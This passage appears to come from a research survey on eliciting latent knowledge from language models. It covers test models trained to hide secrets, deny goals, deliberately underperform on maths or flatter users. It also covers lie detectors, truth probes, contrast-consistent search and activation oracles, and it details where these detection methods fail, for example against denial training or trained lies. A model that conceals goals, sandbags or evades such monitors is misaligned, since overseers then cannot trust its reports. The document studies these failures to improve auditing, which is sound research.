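The success of prefilling depended heavily on wording. In a preliminary test of ten similar openings on the User Gender models, the auditor was right between 45% and 88% of the time. The researchers could pick the best opening because they knew the answers, which someone investigating an unknown secret would not. Almost nothing worked on Taboo when the prompt was direct, apparently because training had suppressed the English word. Asking for the word in another language helped.

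### The baselines a reporter must beat

A reporter that recovers a secret may reveal nothing beyond what the model's text already gives away. In the earlier Taboo experiments, another language model read the hints and tried to guess the word. Over ten prompts, it guessed correctly at least once for 95% of the test models. With five guesses per prompt, the logit lens scored 75% and the sparse autoencoder 55%. With one guess per prompt, both scored 35%. Cywiński and colleagues gave little weight to reading the text as a general method, because a model hiding a goal might not give such useful hints. Still, a reporter that scored 80% on this test would do worse than a language model that read only the hints.

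The comparison with a text reader matters even more when the reporter is a language model, since it may be guessing from clues in the conversation. A fair test gives the text reader the same text and as many guesses as the reporter. It should also include questioning the model directly, with tricks such as prefilling. Running the reporter on the original model, which has no planted secret, shows how much of the reporter's answer comes from the secret.

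AuditBench adds a practical test of whether a tool helps an investigator reach the right conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 question each test model and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best addition, a helper model that wrote many varied passages for the test model to continue without chat formatting, raised this to 58.0%. Similar helpers for the user persona and for prefilling reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

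Without a helper, these three techniques did no better than chat, partly because the investigator often didn't use its tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could have given the model a passage to continue, it never did.

Tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models taught from documents and given the weaker denial training. On models with the stronger denial training, they did slightly worse than chat alone. On models taught from transcripts and given the stronger denial training, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 percentage points. One tool altered the activations to make the model more honest, but the model then often confessed to things it didn't do, and overall success fell to 22.3%.

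The questioning tricks don't always work either. When Sheshadri and colleagues tried them on the rebuilt auditing-game model, prefilling and the user persona both failed after denial training. They found a sparse autoencoder feature that was active where the model exploited its biases, but they didn't test whether it would have helped an auditor find the goal.

### Did the test models believe otherwise?

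These scores depend on the assumption that the test models know what they deny. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of publicly available test models and found limited evidence for that assumption. AuditBench's makers had shown that its models behaved as intended, but not that the models believed anything about their behaviour.

Llama 3.3 70B, the basis of many test models, is also unreliable when describing itself. The original model, which has no planted secret, claimed to have four of the AuditBench habits on 17.5% to 20% of questions about them. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. A confession from a Llama test model is therefore weak evidence that it knows its secret.

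Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute built 13 test models from Qwen models that write out a chain of thought before replying. Some conceal the user's gender, some have habits taken from AuditBench, and some deliberately get maths questions wrong when the question is in English. The researchers kept only replies whose chain of thought clearly showed the hidden belief.

They also tested whether the gender and maths models acted on their beliefs in unfamiliar tasks. Translating "I was very pleased" into French, for example, requires choosing a masculine or feminine form. The gender models made the intended assumption in 60% of such tasks for one version of Qwen and 78% for the other. On 94% of unfamiliar maths problems, the maths models reasoned about underperforming. By comparison, the female User Gender model from 2025 took the user to be a man 23% of the time.

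The researchers compared four lie detectors:

- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's reply and its chain of thought.
- The Apollo probe, based on earlier work at Apollo Research, reads activations from the reply.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads activations as the model answers yes or no to the question of whether it just lied.
- The unrelated-questions classifier uses the probabilities of yes and no on 50 questions that have nothing to do with the reply.

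They first told 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia, using 64 prompts with different motives for lying. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. But when models had learned the lie in training, the three detectors that don't read the chain of thought did much worse.

Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The ranking score is the chance that the detector scores a random lie higher than a random honest answer. The table gives medians.

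| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Ranking score, prompted lies | Ranking score, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's problem is partly its threshold. The probe still tends to score lies above honest answers, but the researchers had set the threshold using ordinary chat, and at that setting the probe flags both about equally often.

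To test whether training caused the low scores on the trained gender models, Cooney and colleagues gave a Qwen model without that training written instructions to conceal the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still scored only 0.50 and 0.51, so they had failed to generalise to this kind of lie even without training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so Cooney and colleagues attribute its drop on the trained models to the training. This control covered only one kind of secret, and the explanation may differ for the others.

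The judge scored 0.82 on trained lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected replies whose chain of thought revealed the model's belief. Researchers must detect a lie before they can show that a test model is lying, so their tests leave out any lie that none of their methods can detect.

### Are planted secrets stored like natural ones?

A planted secret usually comes from brief training on one subject, so it may be easier to find than knowledge from the model's main training, which may be spread more widely through the network. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared the activations of 33 test models with those of the models they came from. The differences revealed what the training had been about, even on unrelated text. An AI investigator that could see these differences identified the training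 objective far more often than one that could only ask questions.

They advise mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while keeping the planted behaviour. Cywiński and colleagues did this for Taboo and User Gender, with ten unrelated examples for every one that taught the secret. In an earlier draft without the extra data, techniques that read activations worked unrealistically well on Taboo. Strong traces of this kind help those techniques, so they can't explain why prefilling and the user persona did better.

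Another approach is to use models that already conceal what they know. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese models trained to censor politically sensitive subjects. Qwen3 models often make false claims about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they know the facts. The researchers tested the models on 90 questions, selected from 960 written by GPT-5.2, and compared the answers with over 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored model.

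Simple methods did well here too. Removing the chat formatting, showing the model examples of truthful answers, and training it on honest answers about other subjects most reliably made its answers more truthful. The best methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, though none removed every falsehood. To detect false answers, Casademunt and colleagues asked the censored model to judge its own replies, which worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored one. Linear probes trained on unrelated statements were about as accurate and needed less compute.

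The researchers favoured questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones they always refused, so a model that censors more consistently might be harder to question. The hidden facts are also public knowledge, so the answers are easy to mark, but the test can't show whether a reporter would state something that no person knows.

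## Does a reporter trained on questions people can check stay truthful on harder ones?

The baseline scheme from Christiano and colleagues trains a reporter on easy questions and relies on it to stay honest on hard ones. The labels for the easy questions can't guarantee this, but researchers can test it on language models. They collect questions with known answers, train a reporter on the easy ones, and use the answers to the hard ones only to score it.

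In most of these tests, the reporter is a linear probe. It reads the activations $h$ from one layer of the main model and computes the probability that a statement is true:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ contains one weight for each activation, $b$ is a single number, and $\sigma$ turns any score into a probability. A score of 0 becomes 50%, and a score of 2 becomes 88%. The usual way to train such a probe is logistic regression, which adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise

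$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if statement $i$ is true and 0 if it is false. If $w$ separates true statements from false ones, researchers call it a truth direction. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has about 4,000 weights. That is far too few to contain a model of human reasoning, so the probe can report what a person would believe only if the main model has already worked it out.

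Some probes use contrast pairs. Each pair is either a statement and its negation or one question with two opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". These two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the effect of the word, researchers average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from the activations of each one, then do the same for the "No" texts. Most of the remaining difference within a pair should then come from one text being true and the other false.

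### Models that make mistakes for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contains Bob. They built 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers, each with its own rule for Bob's errors. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts 37 + 15 = 62 because his rule adds one to the first digit of the true sum. In another, he takes the most populous city in a region to be its capital. The researchers trained eight base models on each dataset separately, producing 96 quirky models.

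They also ranked the questions by difficulty, counting sums with larger numbers and questions about smaller cities as harder. In the main test, they trained a probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The model answers Alice's prompts correctly, so a probe trained on them could learn to predict either the correct answer or the model's answer. Testing it on Bob's prompts shows which one it learned.

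Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by its AUROC, which is the ranking score from the lie-detector tests, here for true items against false ones. Guessing scores 0.5. They then calculated

$$\text{share of the gap recovered} = \frac{A - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}$$

where $A$ is the probe's AUROC on Bob's prompts, measured against the correct answers. The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers in his own prompts.

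The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance when the researchers trained it on Alice's questions and tested it on Bob's. When they trained it on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. Results varied by subject, from 92% for questions about which hemisphere a city is in to 40% for science questions.

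Probes on middle layers worked best. Early layers contained little usable information, and probes on late layers sometimes predicted what the model was about to say instead of what was true. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer where a probe's advantage over guessing reaches 95% of the best advantage at any layer. Developers can apply this rule using only questions they can check.

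The model's activations still contained the correct answers when it was answering as Bob. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts scored 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's prompts. The loss in the main test therefore came from how the probes generalised. The probes were also sensitive to wording. On Mistral 7B, the average share recovered across methods fell from 63% to 41% when the prompts used many different phrasings. It returned to 61% when every prompt ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct.

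Mallen and colleagues also tried anomaly detection, which flags untrustworthy answers without correcting them. They collected the probe scores from all layers into a list $x$ and measured how far it was from the typical list for Alice's easy questions:

$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average list and $\Sigma$ records how the scores normally vary together. The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

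That result depended partly on the names. Every normal example contained "Alice", so a detector could do well by reacting whenever that name was missing. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) replaced the two names with 16 names for each kind of behaviour and tested the detectors on names not used in their training. Detection got worse or failed to improve on every dataset except modular addition, and no detector worked across all models and tasks. On Llama 3.1 8B, average scores for every non-arithmetic dataset were below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

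The quirky models show that a simple probe can follow what a model has worked out even when the model's output contradicts it, but they don't show that the probe is a direct translator. Bob's errors come from artificial rules, and a well-informed person could answer even the hard questions correctly. A reporter that simulated such a person would therefore score as well as one that translated the model's knowledge. Telling the two apart requires questions that the model gets right and careful people get wrong.

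### Searching for truth without labels

If a probe needed no labels, developers could train it directly on questions that nobody can answer, and it would have no human mistakes to copy. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed such a method, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question, CCS minimises the average over all questions of

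$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small when at least one of them is close to zero, which stops the probe from answering 50% to everything. If a probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", its loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, its loss is 0.25. The loss stays much the same if the probe swaps true and false, so another method is needed to determine which is which. Burns and colleagues reported whichever choice was more accurate.

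Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly gave 67.2% after a correction for their bias towards certain answers, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most of them, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

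Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any feature that divides the questions into two groups can satisfy the loss, whether or not it is related to truth. Let $h$ be 1 for the questions in one group and 0 for the rest. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ is perfectly consistent and perfectly confident, so its loss is zero. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can always produce these outputs.

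Farquhar and colleagues' experiments showed that CCS training can find a feature other than the truth. They took prompts asking whether a film review was positive and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS did no better than chance at judging the reviews, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompt included a random opinion from a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. In a subtler test on sorting articles by topic, the prompt described Alice's general attitude without giving her answer. On articles about companies, almost half the CCS probes still learned her opinion.

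This objection applies to human simulators because a person's beliefs are also roughly consistent. A probe that reports those beliefs can have the same low loss as one that reports the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect more elaborate consistency tests to have similar trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would say.

The quirky models were another setback for CCS. It recovered 54% of the gap when Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, but only 15% when they trained it on all the questions. A method that needs no labels is supposed to benefit from training on the hard questions too. However, CCS rarely switched to predicting the model's output, whereas logistic regression sometimes did in late layers.

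*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a repair to the method. It groups contrast pairs by their activations and normalises each group separately, so that a prominent difference such as "Banana" versus "Shed" has less influence. In 2023, EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, had worked on a broader successor called VINC-S (variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision).

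VINC-S scores each statement by how far its activations lie along a direction $w$. It looks for a direction with four properties: scores vary widely between statements, paraphrases get similar scores, a statement and its negation get opposite scores, and true and false examples are far apart where labels exist. Each property gives a matrix, and the method maximises

$$w^T\big(\alpha A_{\text{var}} + \beta A_{\text{inv}} + \gamma A_{\text{neg}} + \delta A_{\text{sup}}\big)w$$

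over all $w$ of length one, where $\alpha$ to $\delta$ set how much each property counts. The solution is the leading eigenvector of the combined matrix, which a computer can calculate directly without gradient descent.

On the quirky models, the best versions of VINC-S averaged an AUROC of 0.648 across all layers. A much simpler probe, which takes the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, scored 0.63. Rewarding opposite scores for a statement and its negation, the idea behind CCS, made the results worse. EleutherAI called the experimental side of the project "largely unsuccessful".

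### What truth probes miss

There is evidence that a probe trained to recognise errors on one task can fail to recognise them on another. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) trained probes to predict when a model's answer was wrong and moved them between ten datasets. On a new dataset, the probes rarely did better than a measure of the model's confidence taken from its output probabilities.

One explanation is that questions can be hard for different reasons. A question about a small town may depend on an obscure fact, while a long calculation takes several steps. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) kept the facts simple and varied the number of steps, asking, for instance, whether exactly two cities in a list of five are in Germany. Probes trained on single facts generalised much worse after only a few added steps. For counting and arithmetic,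 truth also became readable only in later layers of the model.

Poulis and colleagues found that a probe could fail when a statement was simply negated. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on that kind of statement, but on sentences containing "not" they systematically called true statements false and false ones true. Probes on the middle layers handled both kinds.

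A second difficulty is that the harder questions may contain a feature more prominent than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, applied it to harder tasks, and compared it with CCS and several other methods. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. On politicians' statements, almost every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy.

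The number-trained probe did better at spotting malicious computer commands, with an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 on the 8B version. Every method was also about as confident about political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, as about maths. Combining easy labelled questions with CCS helped only in some cases. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because developers would use these methods on questions where they have no answers to check against.

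The most relevant failure for human simulators involves sycophancy. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B science and maths questions, then repeated them with a biography of an expert user who favoured a certain answer. They collected cases where the model switched to the user's answer. They also trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes transferred well between these kinds but scored only about 0.55 on the sycophantic answers, so they barely detected when the model was telling users what they already believed.

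A single probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, including sycophancy, so the information was present. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist alongside narrower ones, and that training on a few subjects may find a mixture that doesn't carry over to others. Chat training seems to make this worse. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the original 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version.

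This favours training probes on many kinds of falsehood. *Telling FIBS* (October 2026) trains probes on 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, many of which end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" It reports that these probes detect sabotage and deception that models don't put into words, in tests that include AI agents and models with hidden goals. But only 5.5% of the transcripts contain written reasoning, so most of the training data doesn't resemble the output of current reasoning models. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026) tested eight older probes on models playing characters who contradict known facts, and reports that role-play and accidental patterns in the training data caused failures.

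More varied training data is more likely to include the kinds of lies a probe will later have to detect, but a lie that fools every labeller may still be labelled as honest.

### Learning from better and better evaluators

Some entrants in the 2022 contest tried to get reliable labels for more questions. One idea was to train in simulated worlds, where developers can look up what happened. The Alignment Research Center objected that simulations realistic and varied enough to replace real data would be extremely hard to build. If developers also trained the main model on real data, a reporter that was honest in simulation might not stay honest about the real world.

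Other entrants proposed a series of increasingly careful evaluators. Let $H(n)$ be the judgement of evaluator $n$, where evaluators with higher numbers have more time, better tools or more scientific knowledge, and the judgements eventually converge on the truth. Developers train a model on $H(1), H(2), \dots, H(N)$ and hope that it extrapolates the trend to the truth.

ARC objects that the model may learn only to simulate $H(M)$, for some $M$ larger than $N$. $H(M)$ is a better evaluator than any in the training data, but it might still miss an attack on the camera that nobody has discovered. If simulating $H(M)$ is simpler and faster than translating the main model's knowledge, nothing in the training favours translation.

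Developers could label each judgement with its number $n$, so that the model has to reproduce each evaluator's errors separately. A single simulated $H(M)$ would then do badly, because it would not make the earlier evaluators' mistakes. But ARC expects the model to learn how the data for each $n$ was produced. If it receives a number far beyond any real evaluator, the most likely explanation may be that someone entered the number by accident, and the answer will be unreliable.

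*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, from August 2026, tries a version of this that uses descriptions instead of numbers. Each training prompt has a label describing the evaluator who will give the model feedback. After training, developers describe a better evaluator than any the model has seen. The researchers compared this method with training without labels and with training on shuffled labels, which controls for the effect of the extra text.

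Their first experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B on political writing labelled as strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative or strongly conservative. They then gave the model a new label, "unbiased", with 1,350 pairs of prompts asking for opposing arguments. A grading model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged 64.8% of the pairs even-handed, compared with 49.8% when the model was trained without labels and 49.4% when the labels were shuffled. The original model, which had no biased training, scored 82.0% with the same instruction, though it refused more often. The labels therefore reduced but did not eliminate the damage from biased data.

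The second experiment trained Qwen2.5 7B by reinforcement learning to check one-digit sums. A number $s$ between 0.5 and 1.5 set how much the evaluator rewarded agreement:

| Model's verdict | Reward if the user's sum is right | Reward if the user's sum is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "You are correct" | 1 or $s$, whichever is larger | $s$ |
| "You are incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

The label gave the evaluator's "suggestibility" as a percentage, from 33% for $s = 0.5$ to 100% for $s = 1.5$. After training, the researchers set the label to 0%. Accuracy averaged 73.8%, compared with 51.5% without labels, and the rate of wrongly approved sums fell from 47.9% to 21.6%. These figures are averages over nine runs. The model learned to follow the label in six of them and remained sycophantic in the other three.

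Neither experiment required the model to go beyond the truth available in its training. An unbiased article lies between the progressive and conservative ones, so the model could interpolate. In the arithmetic task, honesty already earned the highest reward in the half of training examples where $s$ was below 1, so when given the 0% label, the model only had to continue a pattern it had been rewarded for.

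The researchers acknowledge that a model might find an ideal evaluator implausible and predict what a real evaluator would do instead, which is close to ARC's objection. They argue that describing feedback accurately is easier than giving accurate feedback, and that a model will probably take the description at least partly at face value. Testing this would require using evaluators who all share a blind spot during training, then giving the model a label that describes an evaluator without it.

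## Can a separate model learn to answer questions about another model's activations?

A linear probe can answer only the question it was trained to answer. To find out what a model assumes about a user's age, for example, researchers have to think of the question in advance, collect new labels and train a new probe. But they can ask a language model questions in words. If it could also take another model's activations as input, it could serve as a single reporter that answers many questions, including some it wasn't trained on.

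Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, named this task and trained a language model to do it, much as developers train models to answer questions about images. Earlier methods, such as Patchscopes, had inserted activations into an unmodified model that had never learned to interpret them. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains, LatentQA avoids this problem by training the model to translate activations into language.

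Each training example starts with an instruction that puts known information into the activations, such as telling an assistant to act like a pirate. A commercial language model writes the instruction, a question about it ("What is the assistant's tone?") and the answer. The main model then processes the instruction and a conversation, and the second model, the reader, learns to answer the question from the resulting activations. Sometimes the reader receives activations only from the conversation, so it has to detect the instruction through its effect on later text.

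### How an activation oracle works

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained readers on a much wider range of questions, aiming to build a general tool. Their reader is a copy of the main model with an adapter. With the adapter off, the researchers run the model on some text and save the activations from one layer, which are a vector (a list of numbers) for each token (a word or part of a word). They then switch the adapter on and enter a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"

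The first two question marks are placeholders for two saved vectors. After the reader's second layer, the vector $h_i$ at each placeholder becomes

$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

where $v_i$ is the saved vector and the bars denote length. This rescales the saved vector to the length of $h_i$ before adding it. The reader can therefore take vectors from different layers, or the difference between two models' vectors, without further adjustment. Pan and colleagues had replaced $h_i$ outright. When Karvonen and colleagues tried that at the same layer, the vectors at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training.

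They trained each reader on about a million examples:

| Task | Examples | Typical question | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting nearby text | 600,000 | Which ten tokens came before this? | The text itself |
| Classification | 336,000 | Is this statement true? | Seven datasets with existing labels |
| Instructions | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | The language model that wrote the instruction |

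In the text task, the tokens to predict never overlap with those whose activations the reader receives. Any document can supply examples for this task, so they need no labelling.

More varied training helped. The full training mixture gave the best result in ten of twelve combinations of model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. Some of that gain came from having more examples. But of two readers trained on 400,000 examples each, the one whose data included text prediction did better on most tests, although it had seen fewer questions with labelled answers. A plausible explanation is that a reader trained on one kind of question can learn to match a few activation patterns to stock answers, which works less well when the tasks vary.

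### Secrets that are absent from the text

Karvonen and colleagues tested their readers on Cywiński and colleagues' models with planted secrets. They had trained the readers only on activations from the original models, not fine-tuned ones. They demanded the secret from each test model, which didn't reveal it, and then asked the reader a single question about the activations, such as "What is the secret word in this text?"

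The table compares the readers with the best results Cywiński and colleagues had obtained from the same direct demands. It uses their scoring, so the figures for the hidden instruction measure how close the guess came.

| Secret | Activation oracle | Best earlier technique that reads activations | Best technique that needs no activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo word | 21 | 4 | 7 |
| Hidden instruction | 59 | 52 | 97 |
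| User's gender | 97 | 87 | 98 |

The oracle beat the earlier activation techniques on all three secrets, and it needed only one question per secret instead of a separate procedure for each. It still missed about four out of five Taboo words, and for the hidden instruction it did far worse than having the model write the user's next message. The researchers had written two questions for each secret and kept the one that worked better on a separate set of prompts. An investigator who didn't know the secret couldn't choose a question this way.

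Facts about invented people also test whether a reader can recover something that isn't in the text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, fine-tuned models on fictional biographies and then gave them little more than a name. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version with 100 people, shuffling their countries, foods and hobbies so that a name gave no clue. Readers of the open-weight models answered about 14% of questions correctly from the activations for "My name is" and the name, compared with about 5% for the same models without reader training. The reader for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly.

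These low scores may partly reflect how the main models stored the facts. When asked directly, the main models answered over 80% of open questions correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions on the same facts, where guessing gives 50%. A reader can't be expected to find a fact that the main model retrieves only when the question has a familiar form.

### Telling reading from guessing

A reader can answer correctly without learning anything about what the main model worked out. It may recover the input text from the activations and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. To check for this, Li and colleagues gave the input text, instead of the activations, to an ordinary copy of the model. On factual questions from earlier evaluations, the copy and the LatentQA reader both averaged 64% on Llama 3.1 8B. On Ministral 8B, a model from Mistral, the copy scored 68% and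 the reader 61%.

Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. An ordinary model that saw only the reconstruction did at least as well as the reader on four of six kinds of question. The activations therefore held enough of the input text to explain much of the reader's success.

Text inversion closely resembles what ARC's human simulator does, and most of an activation oracle's training directly rewards the reader for recovering nearby text.

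The reader may also answer from its own memory. Li and colleagues trained a reader on fictional biographies, then gave it activations from a main model that had not been trained on them. The activations could not have contained the answers, but the reader still named the favourite food from its own training 45% of the time, with at most ten foods to choose from. When only the main model had learned a set of wholly fictional facts, the LatentQA reader scored zero.

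Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, found a similar effect with topics that Chinese models censor. They ran an oracle based on Qwen3 with and without activations, and it sometimes revealed more without them. The oracle already had the censored knowledge from its original training, and learning to answer questions about hidden information had apparently weakened the censorship.

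They also designed tests in which recovering the text wouldn't help:

- **Missing information.** They gave the main model puzzles that were either complete or lacked a necessary fact, and collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that fitted both versions. The oracle read only the activations for these phrases. It gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact.
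- **Arithmetic.** The oracle had to predict the answer before the main model wrote it. It kept returning numbers such as 10 and 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369.
- **Sycophancy.** The main model changed its answer to suit the user, then justified it without mentioning the user. The oracle separated these cases from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.60. A probe reached 0.77, but the researchers had scored it on its own training data.
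- **Edited reasoning.** They changed an earlier step in the main model's reasoning while leaving the words at the reading point the same. Whenever the oracle's explanation changed correctly, it repeated a keyword from just before those words.

Even without such controls, the oracle's answers were often hard to use. Across 77 questions about the main model's reasoning, a language model judged 49.4% of the answers vague or generic. The oracle was better at detecting deliberate changes to the activations. When the researchers pushed the main model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before an AI judge could find any difference in the text. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that every evaluation include tasks that text inversion can't solve and a run with no activations.

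Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, blame some of the poor results on scoring. Oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. On a sycophancy test, the original oracle had an accuracy of 50%, but comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" produced an AUROC of 0.83. Scoring can't fully explain the earlier result of 0.60, which was already an AUROC, though it came from only 20 prompts.

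The number of activations also matters. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the final token's activations and 2.10 when given those of the last 50 tokens. The higher score beat that of an ordinary copy of the model that had the full text. A fairer comparison would be with a copy trained on the same questions but given text instead of activations. In an early run, such a copy did about as well as the oracle, but the researchers were too unsure of the result to treat it as strong evidence.

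*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) points out that an oracle also answers in plain sentences that don't show how certain it is. Bauer and colleagues had an oracle answer each Taboo question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left an answer for only 19.4% of the questions. Requiring agreement filters out unstable guesses, but it wouldn't filter out consistent errors, such as those of an oracle that returns 10 for every sum.

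### A reader that stops reporting one word

A fine-tuned model's activations differ slightly from those that an oracle trained on the original model has learned to read. *Telling FIBS* mentions this limitation when it applies such an oracle to models with hidden goals. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training the oracle on the fine-tuned model, an obvious remedy, can make it worse at finding the secret it is meant to uncover.

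The experiment used copies of Qwen3-8B, each fine-tuned to play Taboo with one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. A separate reader was trained on activations from each copy, using the same training data every time, and compared with a reader trained on the original model. The table shows how often each kind of reader found the hidden word in copies that gave helpful hints and were fine-tuned without unrelated data.

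| Source of the reader's training activations | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The loss was specific to the hidden word. A reader trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability but could still name most of the other words. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained a main model to hide both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" reader gave a much higher probability to "moon", and the "moon" reader did the reverse. When the main models were trained to refuse outright, all the readers did worse and differed less from one another.

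A linear probe could still identify the missing word from the reader's own late-layer activations far more often than the one-in-five rate of guessing. But in those same layers, the word had fallen in the ranking of the reader's likely outputs. Removing the adapter's changes from layers 18 to 23 restored more of the word's probability than removing them from other layers.

The experiments don't establish why this happens. One possibility is that the secret word leaves a trace in the activations throughout training but is rarely the right answer, so gradient descent teaches the reader to ignore it. The study covers one base model and five words, so the result may not hold for other kinds of secret.

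A reader's failure to mention a secret is weak evidence that there isn't one. Developers need to audit the reader too, for example by planting known secrets in copies of the main model and checking that the reader reports them. They can also compare its answers with those of a reader trained on the original model. But a reader can have a blind spot for a single word, so one that reports "moon" when tested may still miss "leaf". Developers who don't know what a model is hiding can't be sure they have tested the right concept.

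### Labels for activations

Nobody can look at a vector of activations and write down everything it means. *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, which proposes a method that needs no labels, notes that no dataset pairs activations with descriptions of them. Researchers instead start with text whose content they know, run the main model on it and assume that the activations contain that content. This gives them labels for a film review or an instruction to talk like a pirate, but not for a conclusion that only the main model has reached, such as that a theft has occurred.

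The assumption can fail even where labels exist. Bauer and colleagues think that the answers to many LatentQA questions are hard to retrieve from the activations. If the activations don't contain the answer, training rewards the reader for a good guess and penalises it for saying that it can't tell.

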